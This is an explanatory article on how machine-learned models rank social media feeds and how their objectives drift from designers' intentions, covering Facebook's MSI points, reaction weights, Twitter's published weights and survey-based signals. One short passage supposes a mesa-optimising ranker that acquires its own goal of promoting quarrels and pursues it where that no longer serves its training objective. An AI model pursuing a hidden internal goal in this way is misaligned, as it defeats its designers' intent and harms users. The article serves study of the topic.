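# Unintended objectives in the machine-learned models that rank social media feeds

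## How a feed is ranked, and four things "objective" can mean

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn or X. Early feeds showed posts roughly in chronological order. On the large platforms today, software selects and orders the posts, mainly using machine-learned models, which are programs that engineers fit to records of past behaviour instead of writing the rules by hand. Each model estimates something measurable, such as the chance that a particular person will comment on a particular post. The people who build feeds say they want something else, usually for users to see posts they find valuable. An unintended objective is anything a ranking model promotes that its designers did not mean it to.

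Platforms rank posts because people cannot read all of them. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that before Instagram introduced its ranked feed, people missed 70 percent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from their close connections. Several of these authors work on Instagram's policies.

### One post on its way to the screen

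Suppose a woman named Saanvi posts a video of her morning run on Facebook, and her friend Juan opens the app the next day. The example comes from *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, a 2021 walk-through by three Facebook managers, Lada, Wang and Yan. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description (a "system card") last updated on 24 June 2026, still describes the same basic process.

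The system first gathers the posts that Juan's friends, Pages and groups have shared, leaving out any that moderators or software have flagged for breaking the rules. In the 2021 version, it also brought back posts he had not yet seen, and posts he had seen that had since started a conversation among his friends. One person could have more than a thousand candidate posts. A small, fast model cuts these to about 500, which leaves time to run larger, slower neural networks on the posts that remain. Those networks estimate how Juan would respond to each post, and the system combines the estimates into one score per post and sorts by it. Finally, the system applies rules about variety. For example, if two other videos are already at the top, Saanvi's may move down to make room for a photo.

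The system must first search the posts from accounts that Juan does not follow, because there are so many more of them. Engineers call this search candidate retrieval. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes it in detail for Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new things. Several sources each pull hundreds of items out of billions. Some use simple rules, such as taking whatever is trending, and others compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a user or a post as a point in a space of many dimensions. Instagram trains a pair of neural networks, one for users and one for posts, so that a user's point lies close to the points of posts that the user is likely to engage with. The posts nearest to Juan's point become candidates.

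Engagement usually means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and viewing time. Retrieval on Explore already selects for it, so a post that Juan would value but probably not click may never reach the scoring stage. Instagram also trains its light first-stage ranker to predict which posts the heavy second-stage ranker will put in its top places, so the light ranker learns to let through whatever the heavy one ranks highly.

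### The value formula

The combining step is a weighted sum. For a user $u$ and a post $i$,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $k$ on the post (or, for some actions, a predicted quantity such as seconds of viewing), and the weight $w_k$ is a number that sets how much the action counts. Sub-models make the predictions. Engineers choose the weights or set up a procedure to tune them. In Meta's version for Explore, the predicted chances of a click and of a like have positive weights, while the predicted chance that the user will ask to "see less" counts against the post. The documentation for the code X released in May 2026 gives a formula of the same form for its For You feed, with 15 predicted actions.

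Sub-models can rank the same two posts differently. Juan may be more likely to like Saanvi's video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. Suppose the chance of a like is 10% for the video and 4% for the article, and the chance of a comment is 1% for the video and 3% for the article. With a weight of 1 on both actions, the video scores 0.11 and the article 0.07, so the video goes first. If only the weight on comments changes, from 1 to 5, the video scores 0.15 and the article 0.19, so the article goes first.

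Real probabilities are mostly smaller than these. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions also depend on the user's habits. If someone almost never comments, the predicted chance that he comments is close to zero, so the comment term has little effect on the order of his feed.

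### What one feed predicts today

Meta's 2026 card lists ten predictions for posts from friends, Pages and groups. A companion card with the same date, *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, lists ten more for suggested posts. They are grouped below by kind of behaviour.

| | Posts from friends, Pages and groups | Suggested posts |
|---|---|---|
| Passing over | scrolling past a post (two versions, one with more information about preferred formats); skipping a Story; skipping a video channel | clicking "X" on a post |
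| Viewing | opening a story full screen; opening the list of people who reacted; clicking a link to an outside site, and the length of the stay there | time spent looking at a post; spending more time viewing it |
| Reacting and passing on | | liking; sharing; sharing privately on other platforms; taking a screenshot |
| Ties and commitments | strong intent to engage with a connection's posts; strong intent to interact with connections | joining a group; clicking the RSVP button for an event |
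| Asking | clicking "Show more" | clicking "Show more" |

Meta introduces each list as "some of the significant predictions", so there are others, and neither card gives the weights. Nearly everything in the table is behaviour that a server can log. A server cannot log a "strong intent" to engage with someone, so some recorded action has to stand in for it, and Meta does not state which. The cards also list a few inputs for each prediction, including how often the viewer has quickly scrolled past the same friend in the last seven days, the position of the post in the feed, and an embedding that represents the viewer.

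According to Meta's *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025), Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, including those for notifications, comment ordering, tagging suggestions and experiments as well as the main feed. The number of predictions differs from the number of models because a single network often makes several predictions at once. A sub-model is a single predictor, whether it stands alone or is one output of a larger network.

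In October 2026 Meta began to add users' stated preferences to the inputs for Facebook's recommendations. Meta announced in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that users could type what they want more or less of, and that large language models would use the text to adjust recommendations within the same session. Meta presents this as an addition to what it infers from likes, comments and viewing, and gives no measurements of how far a typed request can outweigh those inferences.

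### Training a sub-model

Training starts from a log. Every time the platform shows a post to someone (an impression), it records what the person did next. For a sub-model that predicts comments, the target $y$ is 1 if the person commented and 0 if not. The model takes in the inputs for that impression and puts out a probability $p$. A loss function then turns the mismatch between the two into a single number. A common choice, and the one that Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, use for LinkedIn, is binary cross-entropy:

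$$L = -\left[\, y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p) \,\right]$$

If the model predicts a 10% chance of a comment and no comment comes, the loss is about 0.11. If a comment does come, the loss is 2.30, because the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

In a process called gradient descent, the training software then works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each of the model's adjustable numbers would lower the loss, and moves each number a small step in the better direction. After many impressions, the predictions settle near the frequencies in the log. If 3% of the impressions that look alike to the model drew a comment, predicting 3% for them gives the lowest average loss. The formula has no term for why people commented or whether they were later glad they had seen the post.

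To train LinkedIn's ranking model, Feed SR, engineers take up to 1,000 of each member's recent impressions from a year of logged data, in order, with the member's actions in between. They keep only about one in ten of the impressions that drew no click. The model learns to predict several actions, including "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a threshold that depends on the type of post, and a "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. LinkedIn updates its ranking models with new data every day, and Instagram's engineers wrote in 2023 that they could retrain Explore's models every hour. Each update therefore uses people's responses to posts that an earlier version of the model helped to rank.

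### Four senses of "objective"

People who argue about what a feed "optimises for" may mean what its designers intended, the metric the company uses to decide launches, the loss used to train a sub-model, or what the trained model promotes in practice.

The company's intention is the loosest of the four meanings. Lada and colleagues describe Facebook's primary objective as long-term value for people. Arcamona and colleagues write that Instagram aims at "user value" and does not try to keep people on the platform as long as possible. Outsiders may doubt these statements because they are employees' descriptions of their employer's motives. Even so, the statements define what would count as failure by the company's own standard.

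No log records whether a post was valuable to the user. Facebook surveys users, asking for example whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers to help decide how much each predicted action counts. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli et al., 2020) proposes a more formal method. It treats value as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if the recommendation was valuable and 0 if it was not, and treats clicks, shares and other actions as evidence about $V$. The ideal score is then the probability that $V=1$ given everything the user did. This makes explicit what the weighted sum assumes without stating, which is how strongly each action indicates value.

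Platforms still rely on engagement because they can measure it immediately for every post. Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that there is no good way to measure how one choice about one post affects a distant goal, such as whether a user is content or keeps coming back, while a platform can tell within seconds whether the user clicked. Surveys reach few people and cover few posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a workshop where 18 participants, including staff of seven large platforms, saw much unused potential in signals other than engagement, but named the quantity and quality of such data as barriers to using them at scale. When platforms can't measure what they want directly, they use a proxy, and sometimes they name it after the thing they want. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of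 how likely a person is to "enjoy" a post, based on positive actions, such as likes and comments, and on time spent.

The launch metric determines which models reach the public. Engineers normally measure it with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new system and compare the two groups. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change. When Hertel and colleagues tested Feed SR against LinkedIn's previous ranker, time spent rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%. Members who used LinkedIn daily spent 2.38% more time, while new members showed no statistically significant change. Feed SR now ranks most of LinkedIn's feed.

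In Meta's account of launches on Instagram, engineers also judge changes by time spent. They say a 1% gain in time on the app might justify doubling a model's computing costs, but a 0.05% gain probably would not. This is in slight tension with the statement that Instagram does not aim to maximize time spent. The two are compatible if time is only a rough sign of value, but then the usefulness of the measure depends on how closely time tracks value.

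The same kind of metric can also influence the value formula. Instagram's engineers tune weights partly by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search over settings. They choose the numbers to adjust, a goal metric, and limits on how far certain other metrics, called guardrail metrics, may fall. The procedure then tests different values on live users, sometimes for more than a month. The search does not account for harm that neither the goal metric nor a guardrail metric measures.

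The training loss is narrower still, because it measures only how well one sub-model predicts one recorded event. The trained model in effect promotes the posts and authors that gain exposure under its ranking compared with some other order. No engineer writes this down in advance, and Arcamona and colleagues concede that even developers cannot always predict the output of these systems. On LinkedIn, the stated mission is to make professionals more productive and successful, the launch metrics are time and interactions, and the loss is cross-entropy on events such as long dwell. A rise in time spent does not show which posts gained exposure or whether anyone became more productive.

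Objective drift is a growing gap between what the model actually promotes and what its designers intended. It is easy to confuse with data drift, a change in the statistics of the inputs. For instance, a World Cup fills the feed with football clips, which a model trained on the previous month's data may misjudge. Standard monitoring can catch this problem, and fresh training data will often fix it. Instagram's engineers track calibration, the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate, which should stay near 1. They also track normalised entropy, the model's average loss divided by the loss from always guessing the overall rate, where lower is better.

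Both numbers can look good while the objective drifts. A team might raise the weight on comments a little in each of ten launches because each increase adds some time spent. The sub-model's estimates of who will comment may stay accurate throughout, even as the feed moves steadily towards posts that people argue under. Calibration only compares predictions with recorded events, so it can't show whether an event deserved its weight.

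### Four ways the objectives come apart

A feed full of quarrels could have several different causes, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest cause is a target that the model predicts well but that is a poor stand-in for what people intended. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, as Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Predicting clicks accurately did not help, because a click shows only that the thumbnail attracted the viewer. Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted measure of engagement, is another example. In such cases, people chose the wrong thing to measure or weighted it badly, so better training only makes the model predict the wrong target more accurately.

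A model takes a shortcut when it predicts its target in past data from a pattern that the designers did not intend it to use, even though the target itself may be sensible. LinkedIn members who linger on one post tend to linger on others in the same visit, so Feed SR could use their recorded responses to some posts in a visit to guess their responses to the rest. Those responses do not exist yet when the system ranks a live feed, and Hertel and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the order of posts within each visit during training.

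A model can also perform better by changing its users. Its outputs affect what people see and therefore what they do, and their behavior becomes its next training data. When a model's outputs change its future data in this way, researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift. Suppose a feed shows a casual football viewer so many match clips that he becomes a devoted fan, whose clicks are far easier to predict. The model's loss falls, although it has learned nothing new about his original preferences.

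Finally, "objective" can mean a goal represented inside the trained model, which the model uses to search over options. Theorists call such a model a mesa-optimiser, and its objective could differ from the one used in training. Suppose a ranker was trained where quarrels brought the most comments, and it acquired the goal of promoting quarrels for their own sake. In a country where quarrels drive people away and comments fall, it would still find quarrels and rank them at the top, as skilfully as before.

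## The targets and weights that designers choose

A feed can depart from what its designers want even when every sub-model is accurate, because people choose the targets and weights, and some of their choices will be wrong. Ranking makes these errors larger than they looked in advance, because a ranker selects extreme cases from a large pool, and because people who write posts notice which ones it selects and write more like them.

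### Goodhart's law

In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Part of the trouble comes from selection alone, even if nobody changes what they post. Write a post's proxy score as $P = V + E$, where $V$ is its value to the viewer and $E$ is the error, the amount by which the proxy overstates that value. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. Then among posts with a score of $p$, the average value is

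$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P=p] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,p$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of value and error. If both are 1, half of any high score is error on average. In a post picked at random, the error averages zero. In the top post of ten it averages about 1.1, and in the top post of 1,000 about 2.3. That top post is still a good one, since its value also averages 2.3. But a ranker that could see value directly would have found a post worth 3.2.

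The result is worse if a few posts have very large errors. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates are quarrels, which draw far more comments than their value warrants, and that comments track value closely for the other 990. A researcher who checked 50 posts at random would probably find no quarrels and conclude that comments are a good guide to value. But if a ranker fills the first ten places with the posts likely to draw the most comments, all ten will be quarrels.

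### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook's January 2018 change is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the press in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz used them to reconstruct the change for the Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the company's product managers. Until then they had tried to show people relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more with each other. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to get more out of it.

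According to internal memos and training videos, Facebook also wanted the change to reverse a decline in activity. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared that they would eventually leave. The new feed therefore had two aims from the start, and a rise in comments could meet one of them regardless of its effect on the other.

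Facebook then had to define a meaningful interaction in terms that a server could log. Under its internal point system, a like earned one point. A reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry"), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, a message, a fuller reshare or an RSVP earned 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook used the points to judge whether the change was succeeding and organised the feed to produce as many of them as possible.

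Take a friend's holiday photo, post A, and an article about the closure of a local school, post B, and leave out the multipliers:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a significant comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.95 |

Post B ranks first with a quarter of post A's likes. The two posts would tie if a comment earned 7.5 points, so Facebook could have cut the weight on comments by two thirds and post B would still have ranked first. A large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a comment by one percentage point, the post gains 0.30 points, which is more than post A earns from likes. The score is also the same whether the commenters discuss the school or insult each other.

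By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Researchers at the company blamed the heavy weight on reshared material, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One team told colleagues that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news.

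### Publishers and parties adapt

Goodhart's law also covers what happens when people learn how a ranking works. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that publishers' most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. His example, a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Self-care articles and animal stories had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or do worse on the platform.

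Political parties told Facebook something similar. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Two Facebook researchers recorded this in an internal report in April 2019, without naming the party. In Spain, parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but used what worked. The researchers heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions, as well as their tone, to do better on Facebook.

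These reports are better evidence of how people understood their incentives than of how much the ranking changed their behaviour. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had a commercial interest in blaming the algorithm. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own posts, with no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding by the firm Constella Intelligence that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier however posts were ranked.

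The staff findings are also hard to check. CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, asked in *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021) whether full research designs and statistical appendices lay behind the leaked summaries of experiments. The documents are more credible because parties in several countries, a publisher and Facebook's own analysts all described the same incentive, and because the points are a plausible cause of it.

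### The weight on anger

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like, so an angry face raised a post's ranking score as much as a heart did. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content, as Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) note in *Choosing the Right Weights*.

Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in steps. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists a leaked memo about testing p(anger), the predicted chance of an angry reaction, as a way to reduce the influence of such reactions on ranking. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half times that of a like during 2020, and had set the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September.

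This is about the easiest kind of wrong target to repair, because the unwanted behaviour had its own button and its own weight in the formula. Angry people can also write comments, and the formula treats a comment the same way whatever the mood behind it. Facebook's staff tried to separate good comments from bad ones. Another memo on the list describes a plan to stop engagement bait, bullying and excessive commenting from adding to the MSI metric. But the company needs more classifiers to identify bullying, and each of those makes its own errors.

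### Downstream MSI

Most sub-models predict what the viewer will do. Facebook also had one, called downstream MSI, that predicted what other people would do afterwards. For each post it might show Juan, the system estimated how likely people were to comment on the post or share it as it spread through reshares from Juan to his friends and from them to theirs. A higher estimate made the post more likely to appear in Juan's feed.

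Suppose a comment further down the chain earned the same 30 points as a direct one. A rumour that scores 0.50 on Juan's own predicted behaviour would lose to post B on that score alone. But if the model predicts that showing it to him will lead to an average of 0.02 extra comments from other people, the rumour gains 0.60 and beats post B with a total of 1.10. Juan then sees the rumour because of the comments it is expected to get after he passes it on, though he is no more interested in it than before.

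Posts that spread well among strangers benefited. Facebook's staff called posts "deep reshares" when they reached a viewer who was neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing their spread, because harmful and false posts could go viral before the company caught them. He added that political operatives and publishers said they now relied more on negativity and sensationalism because the algorithm favoured reshares. The model may well have predicted the chains of reshares correctly, but promoting deep reshares conflicted with Facebook's announced plan for a feed built around friends and family.

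In early tests, false content spread less when downstream MSI played a smaller role in ranking civic and health posts. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, and one of the leaked memos is an announcement of a ranking experiment called "Big Levers" for countries at high risk.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then took a wider version to Zuckerberg. According to her memo of April 2020, he did not think the company could "go broad" with the change. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook would therefore judge a fix for MSI's side effects by whether it lowered MSI. If a proxy is wrong, fixing it will often lower the proxy, and under this rule Facebook would then reject the fix.

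The decision also affects whether the outcome can be called unintended. In 2018 Facebook's leaders may not have foreseen that parties would turn negative. James Barnes, an employee who left in 2019, said the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. By April 2020 the staff had described the effect and proposed a remedy, and the chief executive had set a condition on it. From then on, the company was knowingly accepting the risk that the wider feed would have this effect.

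In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that two other large platforms have said they do the same. He could not name them because they said so at an off-the-record workshop.

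Meta reversed part of this policy in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook would again treat civic posts from people and Pages a user follows more like any other content, and would rank them on signals such as likes and views. He called the earlier reduction blunt. In the same announcement, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, which had supplied some of the labels researchers used to count misinformation. Meta's partial lists of predictions from June 2026 do not include commenting, though it may still have a weight.

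### The company's reply

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Wall Street Journal in 2021, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) added evidence from experiments on the company's users. Participants who saw less content from sources that shared their views became more likely to engage with the like-minded content they did see, but researchers detected no effect on their polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs.

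Stone's point about timing is a good argument against the claim that Facebook created partisan hatred, but the staff had claimed only that the 2018 weights promoted divisive posts and gave publishers and parties a reason to make them. A feed can do both without measurably changing anyone's opinions. The experiment in Meta's post also tested a different change, to how much like-minded content people saw. An experiment of this kind cannot show what a Polish party would have posted under other weights, because all the participants used a platform full of posts that people had written for the existing ranking.

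### Weights at Twitter and TikTok

Twitter published its formula in the spring of 2023. This was a first for a major platform, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter's engineers change the weights often and store them separately from the code, so the company had to publish them in a separate file, which it revised soon after the release.

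The revision explains why accounts of the reply weight differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports the weights that a former Facebook data scientist found in the file on 31 March, when a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet. *Insights into Twitter Recommendation System* (2023), by a former Twitter engineer, gives the same figures. The later list, in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, gives a reply a weight of 13.5. According to Landian News, Twitter's engineers said the first numbers were left over from when Jack Dorsey ran the company.

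| Predicted action | First list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweeting it | 1 | 1 |
| Replying | 27 | 13.5 |
| Replying, with the author then engaging with the reply | 75 | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | 12 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 11 | 10 |
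| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −369 |

A reply was worth 27 retweets in the first list and 27 likes in the revised list.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply needs a larger weight to affect the order at all. The ratio between two weights is therefore not an exchange rate between two actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that interprets X's 2026 code, makes this point about newer weights, in which the weight for a like is still 0.5 and the weight for a reply has fallen to 5.

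Even so, replies could dominate the score. A provocative post might have a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a reply that the author engages with, and a 0.5% chance that the viewer will mute, block or ask to see less. On the first list it scores 0.54 + 0.75 − 0.37 = 0.92. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.21. The revised list halves the weight on replies, but the provocative post still ranks well ahead, with 0.65 against 0.14.

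Jeff Allen, the data scientist who found the file, thought it very similar to Facebook's MSI. The clearest difference is the large negative terms, which Narayanan welcomed because they let users improve their feeds by marking what they dislike. But these terms depend on users doing so. Someone who replies furiously to a provocation and never presses mute adds to the positive side of the sum. A later study of the live feed found that X put engagement above all else, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

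Published weights also go out of date or disappear. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had made public by its 2025 release, working back from the finished timeline to what produced each decision. They found 13 places where running code depended on something missing from the release. Most of what drives the feed's visible behaviour, including weights and thresholds, was not included. An outsider can learn the structure of the formula from such a release, but cannot repeat the calculations in the table above for today's feed.

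TikTok's formula reached the public through a leak. Milli and colleagues give it as

$$P(\text{like})\,w_{\text{like}} + P(\text{comment})\,w_{\text{comment}} + \mathbb{E}[\text{playtime}]\,w_{\text{playtime}} + P(\text{play})\,w_{\text{play}}$$

The third term is how long the user is expected to watch. Facebook's points and nearly all of Twitter's weights depend on users pressing or typing something, whereas every viewer produces playtime just by watching. The former Twitter engineer considered this an advantage for TikTok, because a platform learns little from people who read without reacting.

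Viewing time has a different flaw, which Narayanan compares to rubbernecking. People pause at trashy content that they would never like or share. A feed that relies on comments will tend to overrate posts that start arguments, and one that relies on playtime will overrate whatever is hard to look away from. How much TikTok's feed does either depends on the four weights, which appear in the formula only as symbols, without values. TikTok has said that it weights behaviours by their value to a user, but this doesn't specify how that value is measured.

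### A theory of choosing weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg asked which weights would be best in principle. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and the user would, on reflection, value one producer's item more. The platform scores both items with a value formula and shows the higher-scoring one first.

A behaviour can differ from others in three respects. Its *value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Its *noisiness* is the variance of the platform's predictions, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours because there is less data about them. Its *strategy-robustness* is how costly it is for a producer to induce the behaviour without making a better item. For the user, the best weight on behaviour $j$ is proportional to

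$$w_j \propto \frac{\mathrm{VF}_j}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

where $\mathrm{VF}_j$ is the value-faithfulness and $\Sigma_{jj}$ the variance. Suppose that comments have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, while likes have 0.4 and 0.1. The ratios are 2 and 4, so likes should get twice the weight of comments, although comments are the better sign of value. This is an argument against the intuition behind MSI, that an action which means more should simply count for more. It has to count for less if the platform cannot predict it well.

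The two producers each put effort into inducing the behaviours that carry weight, and put more into those that are easier to induce. Because each behaviour is equally hard for both producers to induce, their efforts are equal and cancel out, and the same item ranks first as if neither had tried. The user loses nothing, but both producers have wasted their effort. The best weights for producers therefore favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate, though how easy a behaviour is to manipulate doesn't affect which weights are best for the user.

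That conclusion assumes that an item's value is fixed and that effort only makes people more likely to react to it. The Polish example breaks this assumption, because the party said it had changed what it posted. If two rival parties both post nastier content, the better of the two posts may still rank first, and the user would be no worse off under the model, even though both posts are now worse. Milli and colleagues note that the result would not hold if effort improved the items, and the same objection applies if effort makes them worse.

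They also tried the formula on data from about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They looked at the six one-click reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger) and took "love" as the sign that a user valued a link. They defined the faithfulness of each other reaction as its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they estimated weights from the previous month's data and ranked the links that had at least 100,000 views. They compared these rankings with those produced by weights based on faithfulness alone and by Facebook's actual weights at the time, which were one for a like and five for each of the other reactions.

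The weights that allowed for noise brought more user value to the top than either alternative. They also brought up less misinformation and better-quality websites, although the calculation targeted neither. These results are encouraging, but they come from re-sorting old data, so no one saw the new rankings and no publisher had a chance to respond. The ranking was also the same for every user. "User value" meant agreement with the love reaction, so a publisher who learned that hearts now carried the most weight would have a strong incentive to post whatever collects them.

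### Asking users directly

Platforms now also respond to bad proxies by showing users short surveys about single posts. YouTube has asked whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading, and Facebook has asked whether a post is "good for the world". Because surveys cover so few posts, engineers use the answers as the target for a new sub-model, which predicts how a person would answer if asked. The value formula can include that prediction for every post. Stray told Hendrix that the technology is the same as for predicting clicks and only the target differs.

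The new target has an important advantage, because a survey answer removes some of the ambiguity of a click or a comment. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Stray, former Meta employee Ravi Iyer and others, sets out 20 propositions about such signals and the public evidence for each. Two of them explain why the new target is needed: engagement and quality often conflict, as with clickbait, and giving quality more weight improves long-term user retention.

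Stray cites a 2019 Facebook experiment, the Minimum Integrity Holdout, as evidence for the second proposition. The company removed its quality predictions from some people's feeds, and those people used Facebook less. The experiment removed many quality predictions, including those of clickbait and authoritativeness, so it does not isolate the effect of surveys.

A predicted survey answer is still a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. The answers come from people who are willing to fill in surveys, and they describe a post soon after the person has seen it. The model predicts these answers with some error, and ranking favours the posts with the best predicted answers. Cameron and colleagues describe a leaked Facebook memo, "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", as announcing an experiment to lift political posts that are worth a user's time. The title suggests that Facebook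 was inferring the survey answer from engagement, which would bring back some of the errors of ranking by engagement.

The survey model can still help, because its errors differ from those of the engagement models. People will not necessarily think a post was worth reading just because it drew 16,000 comments, and publishers probably find it harder to trick people into thinking so than into commenting. Iyer and Stray also favour a signal that is easier to collect, the small "X" that removes a post from the feed. Most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users, but people press the "X" more often, and its use correlates strongly with their survey answers.

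None of this changes the feed unless it gets enough weight. Posts A and B from the earlier example have scores of 0.50 and 0.95. If a survey model predicts a 60% chance that the viewer will call A worth their time and a 30% chance for B, a weight of 1 on that prediction raises the scores to 1.10 and 1.25, so B still ranks first. A ranks first only if the weight is above 1.5.

At that point the platform probably loses some comments, and a team that needs to show higher engagement in a short A/B test will have trouble launching the change. Iyer told Hendrix that the benefits of the quality terms took about two years to appear at Facebook, and that it is hard to convince people to accept worse numbers now for better ones later. He said the dominant terms in ranking were still based on engagement.

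## Shortcuts: predicting the right thing for the wrong reason

A sub-model can predict a well-chosen target for the wrong reason. Suppose people reliably say in surveys that posts from a few local newspapers are worth their time, and those newspapers all put the same blue banner on their pictures. A model trained on the survey answers could predict them well by recognising the banner. If a gossip site then copied the banner, its posts would get high scores too. The model would have passed every test on past data, even though the banner has nothing to do with why people valued the posts.

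Training does not prevent this, because gradient descent strengthens any pattern in the inputs that lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern will last. In a well-known medical case, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the ink carried real information, because a doctor may know things that the photograph does not show. But if doctors use the model to help them reach a diagnosis, they will not have marked the lesion yet.

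### Many models with the same test score

Engineers usually test a new model on held-out data, which are impressions from the same log as the training data but not used in training. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a good score often doesn't determine how the model will behave. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that predict the held-out data about equally well.

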